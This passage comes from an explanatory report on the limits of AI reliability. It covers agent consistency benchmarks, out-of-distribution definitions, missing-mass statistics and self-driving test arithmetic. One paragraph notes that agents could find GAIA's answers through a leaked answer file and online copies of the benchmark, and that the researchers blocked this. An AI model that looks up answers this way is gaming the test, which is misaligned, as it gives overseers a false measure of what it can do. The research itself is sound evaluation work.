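The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

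Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. They reran the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with deliberately introduced tool faults, and with changes to details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its own confidence, and they used another language model to look for rule violations. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

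Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the dashboard's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Every agent was more consistent in the kinds of action it took than in their order. Rewording the instructions reduced one agent's accuracy by about a quarter and another's by only 4 percent, so agents that cope well with broken tools can still make mistakes when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models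 were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

The headline comparison between accuracy and reliability is weaker than these findings, because the two scales leave different amounts of room for improvement. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and can hardly rise, since scores on the leaderboard already lie between 0.84 and 0.99, whereas accuracy started low. The lack of progress on discrimination is harder to explain this way, because those scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results also come from only two benchmarks, with a single set of supporting software for each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other software might give different results.

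Their formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake when the paper first appeared in February 2026. For a task with K runs and an observed success rate p̂, it divided the variance among the runs by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which for pass-or-fail results equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The ratio was therefore K/(K − 1) whenever the results were mixed. For five runs, this gave a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the formula replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five, so the metric only counted the tasks with unanimous results.

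Four readers independently pointed this out, and the final version uses

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Under the corrected formula, five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Princeton attributes the mistake to using the sample variance, but switching to the population variance alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left the score at 0. The correction also needed a new divisor, 0.25, which is the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. With only five runs, the corrected scores are slightly too high on average. An agent with a 50 percent chance on every attempt should score 0 but will average 0.2. The main finding still held after the correction.

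The team also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file containing the correct answer and online copies of the benchmark. Such leaks can distort measures of consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will be right every time even if it can't reliably do the task itself.

### Separating what an agent can do from how dependably it does it

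An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random, as with the two classifiers that were both 99 percent accurate. Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft distinguish these patterns by organizing a test into three levels: scenarios, such as retail or banking; the tasks within each scenario; and repeated attempts at each task. For a given agent, each task has its own success probability ρ. These probabilities have mean μ and variance v, which is large when the agent finds some tasks easy and others very hard.

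If a test has M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured average is

v/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN)

where E stands for the average over tasks. The first term reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and the second reflects luck in the attempts. Running each task more often shrinks only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, in which the measured success rate was 48 percent. The correct standard error, a measure of the likely error in that figure, was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it was. The 26 tasks from τ-bench have the same limitation. Five runs of each say a good deal about those tasks, but much less about airline requests in general.

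Milletarì and Kundu then compared a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. They used 507 tasks in five business scenarios. The average success rate rose in all five, by between 4 percentage points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. But with five attempts at each task, the two versions no longer differed significantly in how often at least one attempt succeeded, and with 20 attempts they were almost indistinguishable. The fine-tuned version still scored higher on pass^k. The training mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do some of the time, and added few new ones.

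The averages also hide losses on individual tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are probably noise, since only 164 had 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. Still, the update would have made the agent less reliable for a business that depended on a task that truly got worse, even though the average improved in every scenario.

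### Whether reliability is independent of capability

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy, but they succeeded only in part. In the notation above, an agent's outcome consistency over many runs works out as

(2μ − 1)² + 4v

so it depends on the average success rate as well as on the spread. At 50 percent accuracy, consistency can take any value from 0, when every task is a coin flip, to 1, when half the tasks always succeed and half never do. At 95 percent accuracy it cannot fall below 0.81, and at 99 percent it cannot fall below 0.96. The leaderboard has examples of both effects. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3 percent, while the least accurate agent of all, at 16.7 percent, scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly.

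The Brier score, which is the only measure in the predictability part of the overall score, also depends on accuracy. An agent that cannot tell its successes from its failures could report its average success rate as its confidence every time. It would score 0.75 if it were right half the time and 0.95 if it were right 95 percent of the time, although it would be no better at telling them apart in the second case.

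Reliability and capability can thus vary separately at middling levels of accuracy, but an agent that never fails at a task is both fully capable of it and fully consistent. This gives some force to an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that enough capability would make separate measures of reliability redundant, but the capability would have to be very nearly perfect. An agent with a 96 percent success rate, which would top many benchmarks, still has a 15 percent chance of failing at least once in four attempts. Until agents are much better than that, it is sensible to do as Milletarì and Kundu recommend and report the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k side by side, with enough detail on individual tasks to show which ones got worse.

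### Failures without new situations

None of these failures depends on a new situation. A model can answer a prompt correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, even though the prompt is the same each time. Rewording a request changes the input, and the exact words may be missing from the training data, but "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are both ordinary ways to ask for the same thing. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* were new when the researchers wrote them, but counting mugs is a familiar kind of task.

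Today's leading models therefore fall short of perfect reliability on the inputs they actually receive, whether or not the first two premises of the argument hold. The argument, however, is supposed to apply to every model that anyone could build. Developers can also address intermittent failures without foreseeing new situations. They can take the majority answer from several runs, train further on tasks that a model only sometimes completes, or make its output fully repeatable. But if a model always gives the same output for the same input, its pass@k and pass^k are equal, and each remaining error recurs whenever that input does. Testers can find such an error only if their tests include an input that triggers it.

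## What makes a situation new to a model

The argument against perfect reliability starts from situations that are missing from the training data. Taken literally, this includes nearly every input a model will receive, because exact inputs rarely repeat. For example, none of the NIH test X-rays was in the classifier's training data, yet the classifier ranked them fairly well. If a situation is new whenever the exact input is new, the first two premises are trivially true, but they give no reason to expect an error. The argument needs a narrower meaning of "new" and has to use it in all three premises.

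Researchers have not agreed on a definition of new, or "out-of-distribution", data. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal complain that their field uses the term ambiguously, and they distinguish four types of data it can refer to. They worry that people will make progress on one type and believe they have made progress on all four.

### Damp roads, frozen roads and hand-held stop signs

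*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars to distinguish kinds of new situations. Suppose an engineer plots a car's training data so that drives in similar conditions lie close together. Drives on dry days form one cluster and drives on wet days form another. A drive on a road that is still damp after rain lies between the two. The car might treat the road as completely dry or completely wet, and either could be wrong. A drive on a frozen road lies far from both clusters, and the data may give the car no basis for responding to it.

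Whether the car will cope depends on how braking distance varies with conditions as well as on where the new situation lies relative to the training data. A value between the dry and wet figures is a good guess for a damp road if braking distance rises steadily with the amount of water, but a bad one if the first drops of rain lift oil off the surface and make a barely wet road the slipperiest of all. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines mathematically how far beyond its training range a learned function can remain accurate, and the answer similarly depends on what one assumes about the true function, including how smooth it is. Braking distances measured at 10°C probably carry over to 15°C, but they don't carry over to −5°C, because the water freezes.

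A case can also be missing from the training data even though it belongs to the training distribution. Dry roads are occasionally slippery because someone spilled oil or sand, and a large collection of dry-day drives may include no such road. Koopman compares this to learning the payoffs of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of the grand prize, the most important outcome, are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets have only about a 0.3 percent chance of including a winner.

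New combinations of familiar parts are harder to spot. Any good driving dataset includes stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The objects are the same in both cases, but the right behavior depends on how they are related. No dataset can cover every combination, since just thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion. Most of the missing combinations are harmless. For example, the color of a car parked beside a stop sign doesn't affect how to drive.

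The last kind of case is the concept shift described earlier, in which the input is familiar but the right answer has changed. For example, people ask a chatbot who the prime minister is in the same words before and after an election, though the answer may have changed. A definition of novelty based only on inputs would miss this kind of case. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact that appears neither in its training data nor in anything it receives afterwards.

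What people find unusual is a poor guide to what is new to a model. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common, but they were new to that system. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road.

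He goes further, saying that any mistake a self-driving car makes is by definition an edge case unless equipment is defective. This rule is useful for engineers who might otherwise excuse a failure as a freak event. But it would make the argument against perfect reliability circular, because "models fail in new situations" would be true by definition. It also fits poorly with language models' intermittent failures, since a prompt doesn't become new between one run and the next.

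### Inside and outside the convex hull

Geometry seems to offer a more exact definition of a new situation. If each training example is a nail in a board, the examples' convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the nails. It contains every point that is a weighted average of the examples. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. In Koopman's picture, the damp road is inside the hull and the frozen road is outside. One might expect models to be safe inside the hull and at risk outside it.

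Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this picture misleads when each case consists of many numbers instead of two. A case lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its numbers is higher than the same sum for every training example. Each additional number creates more of these sums, and so more ways for a new case to set a record. They cite a theorem about N examples drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the next example falls inside the hull tends to

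0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d, and 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d

If examples made of 100 numbers each are spread evenly through a ball, it takes about 11 trillion of them before a new one is likely to fall inside their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, but the intuition carries over, since a new photograph is inside the hull only if it is an exact blend of training photographs.

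New photographs can still fall outside the hull of the training data after a network has converted their pixels into more meaningful features. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using a million for training and 100,000 for testing. Their network turned each photograph into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test photographs lay inside the hull. With 20 numbers, 26 percent did, and with 30, only 1 percent did. Keeping more numbers can only move photographs out of the hull, so with all 512 practically every test photograph is outside. Image networks still classify most such photographs correctly, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a model fail.

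Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The midpoint of an arc lies between the arc's two ends when measured along the curve, but it is not on the straight line joining them. He trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tiny photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes only four, while preserving the network's accuracy. Nearly all the test cases fell inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create this impression. When they compressed the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, the resulting pictures wrongly suggested interpolation.

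Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than whether a case was inside the hull. This result doesn't depend on who is right about the hull. He could compare cases inside and outside it because about half the test cases fell inside when he compressed them to 16 numbers. The networks usually handled cases just outside the hull correctly, but they were at risk of errors on cases inside it that were far from any training example. The networks and tasks were simple, and he measured distance in each network's own representations, so the same picture could be close to the training data for one network and far from it for another.

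A single change in conditions can make some inputs new to a model but not others. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) tested a network trained on handwritten digits on printed ones. The network did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, but poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

### Tests for models trained on the web

These experiments were possible because the researchers knew what was in the training data. When a model is trained on much of the web, outsiders often don't know what the data contains, and even the developer can't inspect all of it. Wang and colleagues add that such models go through several stages of training, and an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. A coding request in an odd format may involve only things the model met in its main training, yet look unlike any instruction in the later stage that taught it to follow instructions.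 The model then fails to do as asked, even though it has the necessary knowledge.

Standard tests of novelty are less informative for models trained on images from the web. The widely used ImageNet-C test blurs pictures or adds noise to them, which made them new to networks trained on ImageNet's clean photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same defects. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C either because it handles unfamiliar distortions well or because it trained on similar pictures.

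They therefore designed six distortions too strange to be common online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches cut from other images. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 pictures from each of 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which made more than 130,000 test images. They tested 58 models and 19 people, and the people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

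| Tested on LAION-C | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Best model (EVA-G) | 67.5 |
| Best person | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 |
| Average person | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet | 19.9 |
| Guessing | 6.3 |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Even these older models were right far more often than chance on distortions they had probably not been trained on, and the best of them beat every person in the study.

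It is harder to establish whether the distortions were new. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also treat the models' lower scores as evidence of novelty, but this evidence is weaker, because a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. They largely resolved this doubt by giving one model extra training on other pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics. The information was still in the pictures, so much of the original error came from unfamiliarity.

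Researchers can make a situation new to a model by removing examples of it from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP had a reputation for recognizing drawings and paintings as well as photographs. The researchers trained one version on 57 million web images after filtering out drawings, paintings and other artwork, and another on 57 million random web images, of which roughly 8 to 14 percent were artwork. On test sets that contained only artwork, the first version got 17.8 percent right and the second got 39.6 percent. The two versions were about equally good on photographs.

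*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, removed the training images most similar to the test images and found little loss of accuracy. But the remaining data still included at least 11 million pieces of artwork. A drawing can therefore be absent from the training data in two senses. Removing its near-copies made little difference, but removing drawings in general cut accuracy by more than half. Even then, the model's 17.8 percent accuracy was far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, so it had learned something about drawings from photographs alone.

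Text has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for test questions that appear there in different words. The training data of Olmo, an open language model, contained equivalents of 76 percent of the problems in the programming test CodeForces and of every problem in MBPP, another programming test. Further training on such equivalents, at realistic rates, raised scores by 10 to 11 percentage points on other questions from the same test, but mostly did not raise scores on similar tests. A model can therefore do better on a question with new wording, and even new content, because it is familiar with that style of test.

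One way to be sure that a situation is new to a model is to control its training data. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a language model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to a chosen share of the words. This setup gives more control but is less realistic, since any model trained on the web has been trained on a great many typos.

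Other researchers look at how well the model learned its training data, rather than at what the data contained. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, gave CLIP-type models further training on some styles of image and tested them on others. The similarity between a test image and its closest match in the LAION pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the model had matched the image to its correct label before the further training predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched. This is partly unsurprising, because the score comes close to measuring whether the model could already label the image correctly. Still, the results show that having similar pictures in the pretraining data was not enough to make the models accurate.

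Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench*, a test of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. They argue that an unseen category no longer makes sense as the criterion for a new situation when models are trained on the open web. They look instead for common objects that such models have probably learned badly, because the objects are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. The ten current vision-language models they highlight did notably worse on these questions, even though the categories were ordinary. They chose the questions partly by where other image models gave weak scores, which accounts for some of that drop.

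### A working definition

In this report, a situation is new to a model when what the model learned is not enough to determine the right response. Whether a situation is new depends on the model as well as the data, so the same X-ray can be new to one classifier and not to another.

A simple classifier shows what "settle" means. Suppose it separates two classes with a flat boundary, and many boundaries would sort all the training examples correctly. If every one of them puts a new case on the same side, the examples settle its label. If some put it on one side and some on the other, the examples leave the label open. The statistician Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. For a boundary with d adjustable numbers, N examples that are not specially aligned, and an average over all the labelings that some boundary could produce, the share of open cases when d is large is about

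1/(N/d − 1) if N > 2d

and close to 1 if N is smaller. With ten examples per adjustable number, about 11 percent of new cases are open, and with a hundred, about 1 percent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's theory to data that occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as real images do. The number of examples a classifier can separate then depends on the dimensions that the data span, which may be far fewer than the number of pixels.

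Many boundaries can fit the same training data, and training picks one of them, so a model gives an answer even when the data leave a case open. In an open case, the answer depends on accidents such as the random numbers training started from. Developers can look for open cases by training several models on the same data and seeing where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case is not new, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut or outdated answer. Such cases are also new, because training has settled on the wrong answer. A model cannot be relied on to detect that a case is new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label something else as one of them.

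Under this definition, the damp road is new only if the car has not learned how grip changes with water, and the hand-held stop sign is new only if the car has not learned what a worker holding a sign means. An unfamiliar X-ray of a familiar condition is usually not new. A model can fail intermittently even in a situation that its training did settle. It can also get a new situation right by luck, so the third premise, that a model will be wrong in some new situations, still needs its own argument.

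## Why some situations will always be missing from the training data

The argument's first two premises, that training data leave some situations out and that some of these will occur in deployment, are claims about probability. Statisticians were working on this problem long before machine learning. An ecologist may want to know how likely the next butterfly caught is to belong to a species nobody has caught before, and a literary scholar may want to know how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) treats both as questions about missing mass.

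### Missing mass

Suppose that every case a model might meet belongs to some kind, and that the next case is of kind i with probability pᵢ. The missing mass, M, is the total probability of the kinds that never appeared in the training data, which makes it the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind. A kind with probability p stays out of n independent observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

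E[M] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all kinds.

A kind of situation adds almost nothing to this sum if it is common, because it is nearly certain to appear in the data, or if it is very rare, because it hardly ever comes up. The most a single kind can add is only about 0.37/n, when its probability is about 1/n. With plenty of data, the missing mass can therefore be large only if there are very many rare kinds.

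The missing mass also depends on how finely one divides cases into kinds. It is close to 1 if every distinct X-ray is its own kind, and 0 if all X-rays are one kind. The useful division for the argument against perfect reliability puts two cases in the same kind when learning the right response to one is enough to get the other right. Nobody can write that division down for a real model, so the calculations below show how missing mass behaves but don't measure it for any particular system.

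### Short tails and long tails

If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of case and a developer collects 20,000 observations, the probability that a given kind is missing from the data is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The chance that at least one of the thousand is missing is about 1 in 500,000.

Now imagine a world with endlessly many kinds, in which the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i². The most common kind makes up 61 percent of cases and the hundredth about 1 case in 16,000. For large n, the expected missing mass works out as

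E[M] ≈ 0.69/√n

After 20,000 observations, the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind, is about 0.0049, or roughly one in 200. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data, and cutting it to one in a million would take about 480 billion observations.

*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) compares these two patterns with a third, in which probabilities fall geometrically. If each kind is half as likely as the one before, there are still infinitely many kinds, but the missing mass shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

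| How probable the kinds are | Expected missing mass after 20,000 observations | After 80,000 | Chance of an unseen kind in the next 1,000 cases, after 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely kinds | 0.000000002 | Practically 0 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Each kind half as likely as the one before | 0.00007 | 0.00002 | 7 percent |
| Probabilities fall as 1/i² | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 99 percent |

Probabilities can also fall more slowly than 1/i². If they fall as 1/iᵃ, where a > 1, halving the missing mass takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data. This means 8 times as much data when a = 1.5 and 2,048 times as much when a = 1.1.

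Premise 1 is therefore certain to hold wherever there are infinitely many kinds, since no finite dataset can include them all. How much this matters depends on the tail, the rare end of the distribution. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) note in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that tails like 1/iᵃ, known as power laws, appear in data from many fields. Developers can look for a power law in their own data by tracking the share of observed kinds that appear exactly once. Under a power law, this share stays about the same as the dataset grows. It is about half with 1/i², whereas with 1,000 equally likely kinds it soon drops to zero.

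### Why "inevitably" follows

If the missing mass is M, and N independent cases arrive in deployment, the chance that at least one is of an unseen kind is

1 − (1 − M)ᴺ

Unless M is zero, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. The word "inevitably" is accurate in that sense, but an unseen kind may take a long time to appear. Suppose M is one in a million. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day has a 3.6 percent chance of encountering one within a year. An online service that handles a million requests a day has a 63 percent chance on its first day and a 95 percent chance within three days.

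The formula assumes that the model doesn't change. A developer could instead retrain it after every surprise, which would lower M each time. In the 1/i² world, new kinds would still keep appearing, though more and more slowly. The first 20,000 observations include about 195 different kinds, and the next 60,000 add about 195 more.

### A billion miles of testing

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, used simple arithmetic to show how a long tail of rare situations affects testing and repair. He assumed that a self-driving car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and that its developers drive it for a billion miles (about 25 round trips on every road in the world) and fix whatever goes wrong. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

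If there are 100 kinds, each occurs on average once every 100 million miles, so the developers see each about ten times and may fix them all. The chance that they never see a given kind is only about 1 in 22,000.

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 billion miles, and the developers see about 1 percent of them. Fixing all the ones they see raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Even if every repair worked, doubling the original distance would take about 68 billion more miles of testing.

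In both cases, the car was equally dangerous before testing and its developers recorded about 1,000 surprises, so they could not have used the failure rate to predict whether a billion miles of testing would make the car safe. In Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a long tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing. He presents this as a possibility, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

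### The Good–Turing estimate

The developers could tell whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000 by counting repeats in their log of 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, almost every kind would appear several times. If there are 100,000, about 990 of the surprises would be of a kind that appears only once.

I. J. Good turned this idea, which he credited to Alan Turing, into a formula in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a car's log lists 20 objects that it found on the road:

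| Object | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 7 |
| Cardboard box | 4 |
| Branch | 3 |
| Tire | 2 |
| Dog, mattress, ladder, deer | 1 each |

Four kinds occurred once, so the next object has an estimated 4/20, or 20 percent, chance of being a kind not on the list.

This works because each object in the log can be treated as a new observation and compared with the other 19. Every bag, box, branch and tire has another of its kind among them, but the dog, the mattress, the ladder and the deer do not. So 4 of the 20 objects would have been new to a log of the other 19. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) shows that the average value of the estimate from n observations exactly equals the expected missing mass after n − 1. This is true whatever the probabilities are, provided the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

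Individual estimates can be far from the true value, especially in small samples. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) adapts the estimate to decide when an algorithm should stop searching for better solutions, and warns that this variability could end the search too early. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. This bound allows a typical error of up to 0.18 for the log of 20 objects, nearly as large as the estimate, but only 0.006 for 20,000 observations. The same paper shows that no other method can get the worst case below 0.25/n, which leaves limited room for improvement.

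### Why rare disasters are hard to estimate

An error of 0.006 is far too large for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Even with a million observations, the bound allows a typical error of about 0.0008. An estimate of zero would be within that margin whether the true missing mass was one in ten thousand or one in a million. Yet over 10 million uses, the higher value would produce about 1,000 cases of unseen kinds, compared with about 10 for the lower one.

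Distinguishing such cases requires an estimate with a small relative error, one that is off by only a small fraction of the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can achieve this for every distribution, however much data it has. For any method, there is some distribution on which its relative error exceeds a fixed level, with at least a fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

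The proof builds pairs of distributions that can produce the same data but have different missing masses. It starts with kinds whose probabilities halve at each step: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each kind after the first into two, one with a quarter of the probability and the other with three quarters, without revealing which is which. A sample can include one member of some pair and every more common kind, but neither the other member nor anything rarer.

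The kinds rarer than this pair have the same total probability as the pair. If the unseen member has three quarters of the pair's probability, the missing mass is 1.75 times the pair's probability, and if it has one quarter, the missing mass is 1.25 times. The sample is the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. More data would show which member is more common, but the same uncertainty would then apply to a rarer pair.

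The theorem is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The error it guarantees is tiny, since the proof uses 0.0001 for both the relative error and its probability, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best values. It also rules out only a method that works for all distributions. An engineer who knows that the probabilities fall geometrically, but not how fast, can estimate the rate from the data and use it to estimate the missing mass.

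The Good–Turing estimate tends to have a smaller relative error when the tail is long, because many kinds then occur exactly once in the data. In the 1/i² world, 20,000 observations include about 98 such kinds, and the estimate is typically off by about 12 percent of the true value. Ayed and colleagues show that under a power law, its relative error shrinks about as fast as any method allows. Estimation is harder when the tail is short and few or no kinds occur exactly once. A developer may then be able to say that the missing mass is small, but not whether it is small enough for an aircraft or an X-ray classifier.

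### What a clean test record shows

Instead of estimating the missing mass, a developer might point to a long run of tests without a failure. If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate p. The earlier figure of 1 in 2,000 for 6,161 error-free X-rays came from this rule. A single failure in n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

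Evidence that a driverless car is safe accumulates slowly because fatal crashes are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer would need 300 million miles without a death. A study by the research organization RAND, cited in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, found that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability.

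These figures assume that nothing changes during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate the experience collected so far. Another engineer replies that the calculation is still useful as a best case. A claim is too optimistic if the evidence would not support it even if nothing had changed.

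### The "more data" objection

Collecting more data can address premise 1, but progress is slow if there are many rare kinds of situations. Collecting a rare case may not be enough, because the model also has to learn from it. Liu and Feng call this difficulty the curse of rarity. Training adjusts a model according to an average over many examples, so if only one example in a million carries information about crashes, random variation from the others can obscure it. Under a simplifying assumption, they show that the variance of the training signal is then at least a million times what it would be if the irrelevant examples contributed nothing.

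One remedy is to train on the informative cases, including near misses as well as crashes, since a model also needs examples of getting out of trouble. A developer with a large fleet can search its recordings for these cases, which makes each mile of data more useful. But someone still has to recognize which events are informative, and the recordings contain only events that have already happened.

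A better reply is that models, like people, can generalize, so they don't need an example of everything. Olson told Tech Brew (2026), in an interview about driverless cars, that new drivers get about six hours of lessons and can then reason their way through much of what they meet. A model that learns a general rule, such as how water affects grip, treats many kinds of situation as one, so a better model can have a smaller missing mass even with the same data.

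*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact error rate of a model that applies a general rule but also memorizes the right answer to every training case the rule gets wrong. Such a model errs only on unseen cases that the rule gets wrong, so its error rate is the missing mass, or total probability of unseen cases, in the region where the rule fails. If 0.5 percent of cases are unseen and the rule is right about 90 percent of those, the error rate is 0.05 percent.

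They estimate this rate by counting only the kinds that occurred once and that the rule got wrong. The estimate can fail because the same data shaped the rule, but they prove it is accurate if the rule comes from a set of rules with limited capacity.

Generalization reduces a model's errors in situations missing from its training data, but may not eliminate them. For the error rate to be exactly zero, the learned rule must be right about every kind of unseen situation that can occur, and no one can confirm this from the training data alone.

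### Simulated data

Simulation lets developers create rare cases on demand. DNV's *why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied ai* gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are safe, so random tests reveal little about what happens when the car in front brakes hard at close range. Developers can instead simulate the dangerous combinations far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, they can make it 100,000 times as likely and count each occurrence as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand runs then yield about 100 failures, and the estimate still averages one in a million.

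This works well for dangers that engineers can describe, but it's less effective in complicated surroundings, because the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most existing methods of this type apply only to simple driving scenarios.

A simulator that combines familiar parts at random can produce scenes that nobody imagined, so Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of is slightly too strong. But the simulator can't include a part that nobody put in, and someone or something has to supply the right response to each scene. Koopman expects that training data from generative AI will probably help with new combinations but not be enough, because a generator has statistical limits of its own.

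### A restricted domain

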